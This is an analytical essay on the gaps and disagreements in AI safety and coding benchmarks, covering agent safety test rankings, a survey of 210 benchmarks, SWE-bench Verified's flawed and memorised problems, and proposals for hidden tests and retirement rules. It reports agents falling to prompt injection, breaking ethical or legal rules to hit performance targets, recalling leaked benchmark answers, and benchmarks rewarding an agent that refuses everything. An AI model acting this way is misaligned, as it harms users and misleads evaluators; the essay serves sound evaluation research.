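Safety tests for AI agents can share the same gaps even when their authors work separately. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. In 34 of them, the agent works in a simplified, isolated environment, and in 26 it has only a fixed set of tools. Twenty-four measure safety without measuring whether the agent is useful, so an agent that refuses everything would get an excellent score.

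None of the 40 benchmarks is mainly about robustness, such as whether an agent that behaves safely still does so when someone rewords the request. Nor does any of them test what happens when an agent summarises a long conversation to save space and drops a safety instruction, such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite a real incident of this kind.

Simplified environments may also make agents look safer than they are, because the agents never get the chance to do much damage. In OpenAgentSafety, which provides real tools such as a browser, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to. In ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools, even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. The tasks and models also differ, so the environment may not explain the whole gap.

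### Do different tests agree?

Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four agent benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks would rank the models in the same order. AgentHarm tests compliance with harmful requests, and AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test resistance to prompt injection. ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target. The table shows how often five of the models behaved unsafely.

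| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured agreement across all four tests with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. They got 0.10. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the study found no sign of agreement.

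They don't report how often two tests disagreed about which of two models was safer, but readers can count this from their published scores. The counts below cover the 11 models that completed every test and leave out ties and InjecAgent, on which ten of the 11 models scored zero.

| Tests | Pairs of models ranked in opposite orders |
|---|---|
| AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench | 19 of 49 (39%) |
| AgentHarm and AgentDojo | 29 of 46 (63%) |
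| AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench | 40 of 49 (82%) |

Two unrelated tests would disagree on about half of the pairs, so the 82% suggests that models which resist prompt injection are more likely to break rules to meet a target. However, the relationship was no longer statistically significant after Li and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they made. Many of the disagreements also rest on tiny differences. Each model faced only 50 AgentHarm requests, so scores of 4% and 6% differ by one request.

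Much of this disagreement is harmless, because the tests measure different things. That doesn't easily explain the prompt injection results. Every AgentDojo attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no InjecAgent attack did, although both tests are supposed to measure the same weakness. Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo result to very capable agents following every instruction they see, but such agents should have followed InjecAgent's instructions too. Differences in the attacks or in how the researchers ran the tests more likely explain the results.

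If the industry adopted only AgentDojo, it would therefore worry most about a different set of models than if it adopted only InjecAgent. Li and colleagues recommend a common set of eight to ten benchmarks that covers every kind of risk. That would be safer than a single test, but someone would still have to find out why two tests of the same risk disagree so completely.

### What 210 benchmarks leave out

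Yu and colleagues found similar gaps in their survey of 210 safety benchmarks of all kinds. In 66% of cases, the authors did not explicitly state the risks their benchmarks "uncover", which in context seems to mean the risks they leave uncovered. A developer that adopts such a benchmark has no list of what else it needs to test.

Another 79% rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. This makes scores easy to compare, but a rude remark and help with building a bomb can count as equal failures. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

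A pass rate also doesn't measure how often users make the kind of request being tested. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, refused similar shares of requests for sexual content (82.6%) and requests about violence and extremism (84.7%). But in a large collection of real conversations, requests for sexual content were about 7.5 times as common. Yu and colleagues multiplied the failure rates by how common the requests were, and estimated that users would get the model to produce forbidden sexual content about once in 100 requests of any kind, and violent or extremist content about once in 800.

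The same method would be misleading for biological weapons, where one success could matter more than a million harmless conversations. Most benchmarks don't measure how often a failure would happen or how bad it would be, and developers need to know both.

Yu and colleagues describe their exact counts as indicative because people had to judge how to classify each benchmark. Small errors would not change the general picture. Eighty-nine percent of the benchmarks use fixed data, which also makes it easier for developers to train on the questions, intentionally or not.

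### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests coding ability rather than safety, but OpenAI and Anthropic both used it to help judge whether their models could automate AI research. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and kept 500. For each problem, a model must fix a real bug in public software, and automatic checks determine whether the fix works.

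By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test was at fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Some automatic checks required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so they rejected fixes that worked.

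That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, a model could not legitimately score above about 84%. The leading models were already within a few points of that.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per problem. All three could recite details of some problems or their solutions. One OpenAI model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning drew on knowledge of a later version of the software.

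Bad checks make a model look less able than it is, while memorised answers make it look more able. A score that is too high is the bigger problem for most customers, but a score that is too low is worse for a safety team that wants to know whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, its page of independent test results. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but the recommendation didn't last. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the new test's problems were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the announcement to 8 July, four and a half months after OpenAI recommended the test.

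The Center for AI Safety had reproduced OpenAI's scores on the same test, SWE-Bench Pro. Repeating a test can confirm that a company reported its score honestly, but not that the questions were good.

Still, the story partly supports the use of common tests. OpenAI could look for leaked answers in its rivals' models because everyone used the same public problems. A company's private test may have just as many broken questions, but outsiders could not find them.

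### When developers share a contractor

A contractor that runs tests for several developers can repeat the same mistake with each of them. Irregular was Anthropic's partner in the cyber tests that, according to The Next Web, went wrong after a misunderstanding about internet access. It has also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Reflection AI. The same thing could happen to those customers if the misunderstanding came from Irregular's usual way of setting up tests, but it is less likely if the problem was specific to the work with Anthropic.

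A contractor that discovers a fault in one company's tests can check its work for all its customers, which is an advantage of sharing a contractor. But its contracts may be confidential, so developers would do well to agree in advance that it can warn its other customers about a fault.

### When passing becomes proof

Even a good test can do harm if people trust it too much. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are at risk of trusting their tests this way. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept of normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in shuttle booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time a shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until managers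 launched *Challenger* in freezing weather over the engineers' objections.

Barkett and colleagues see a parallel in AI. A company runs the standard tests and releases its model, and nothing terrible happens. The company takes this as evidence that the model and the tests are sound, and finds it harder to justify stricter tests for the next model. They add that in a young industry with no mature standards, common practice becomes the standard. On this view, people are less likely to ask whether a test is good enough as more developers use it.

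Barkett and colleagues offer no direct evidence that this has happened. They rely on a comparison with three disasters, which they chose because investigators had documented them well, and acknowledge that "consistency is not proof".

Developers' behaviour gives this claim mixed support. Anthropic keeps its safeguards against known biological weapons whatever its models score on the VCT, and OpenAI publicly criticised a benchmark it had built, which suggests that neither company takes a good score as proof of safety. On the other hand, Anthropic skipped expert red-teaming for Claude Opus 5. That decision may have been reasonable, but a company that did this for one model after another could end up with models very different from the last one it tested thoroughly.

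Barkett and colleagues suggest a better way to check: companies that are learning should change their policies when new safety information appears, while companies that are normalizing deviance should loosen them when competition gets tougher. The changes described in earlier sections include evidence of both. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic decided to drop its DNA-screening test, because of technical doubts about what the scores meant. But Anthropic and other developers also added clauses that let them take rivals' weaker safeguards into account, and several weakened their pledges to pause. These few cases suggest that developers are learning which tests to use while becoming more relaxed about what a bad result would oblige them to do.

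### A common core with private tests

Developers can limit shared blind spots by running a few common tests and adding private ones. Suppose that, in the earlier example, all three developers run the common test and each adds a private test that independently misses the trait 20% of the time. The chance that all three developers miss the trait falls from 20% to 0.16%, and the chance that at least one does falls from 20% to about 10%. If the private tests share the common test's blind spot, the improvement is smaller.

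The private tests should therefore differ from the common core in both method and questions. If the common test is multiple-choice, a developer would learn more from watching biologists work with the model than from writing another hundred questions.

Outsiders must take the results of private tests on trust. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a compromise for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors would publish their test materials by default. If publication would be dangerous, they would show the materials to a confidential panel or to approved auditors. If they couldn't do that either, they could still mention the result, but not use it to claim that a model was safe enough to release.

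The last rule is the most useful because it gives companies a reason to let somebody check their claims. But a conference can enforce it only on the papers it accepts. A regulator, an auditor or the planned standards body would have to apply the same rule to claims that developers publish in system cards.

### Hidden and changing questions

Hidden questions make it harder to train to the test. They also make it possible to measure how much training to the test has gone on. Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems it has never seen, and has memorised the answers to 30% of the public ones. Its score on the public problems is:

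0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, or 72%

If a model scores 72% on a test's public problems and 60% on equally difficult hidden ones, the 12-point gap shows that the public score is too high. SecureBio already makes a similar comparison using the tasks it keeps private.

When someone tests a model that runs on its developer's computers, the developer receives every question and could keep a copy, so the questions may not stay secret. The tester needs either the developer's promise not to keep them or new questions for the next round. Marking the questions with canary strings helps only if developers search their training data for those strings and remove the marked text, as OpenAI recommends.

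Adding new questions to a test makes its scores hard to compare with earlier scores, as Anthropic found when it updated its version of the VCT. Test makers can keep some old questions in each new version, or run older models on the new version. Both take extra work, and old questions are the most likely to have leaked. Still, some uncertainty about trends is a smaller problem than scores that mostly measure whether a model has memorized the answers.

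### Rules for retiring a test

A retirement rule written before anyone knows the scores would make it easier for developers to drop a test they keep only for continuity. For example, the test's maker could review the questions whenever the best models stop improving, and withdraw the test if the percentage of broken questions is larger than the differences between leading models' scores. SWE-bench Verified would have met the condition for withdrawal, since at least 16% of its problems were flawed and scores had risen only six points in six months.

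Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors say when and how they will update a test, and keep a record of each version. This work costs money for as long as the test is in use, and authors who don't know whether anyone uses their benchmark can't be expected to maintain it for free. Developers that benefit from a common test should help pay to maintain it, but they shouldn't decide alone when to retire it, because a company might want to drop a test as soon as its own model does badly.

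A test can also be useless for one purpose but still useful for another, as Cybench is for weaker models. A rule for retiring tests should therefore name the decision for which a test is no longer good enough. Otherwise, a new developer may lose a useful warning, or a leading developer may keep citing a score that is no longer informative about its models.
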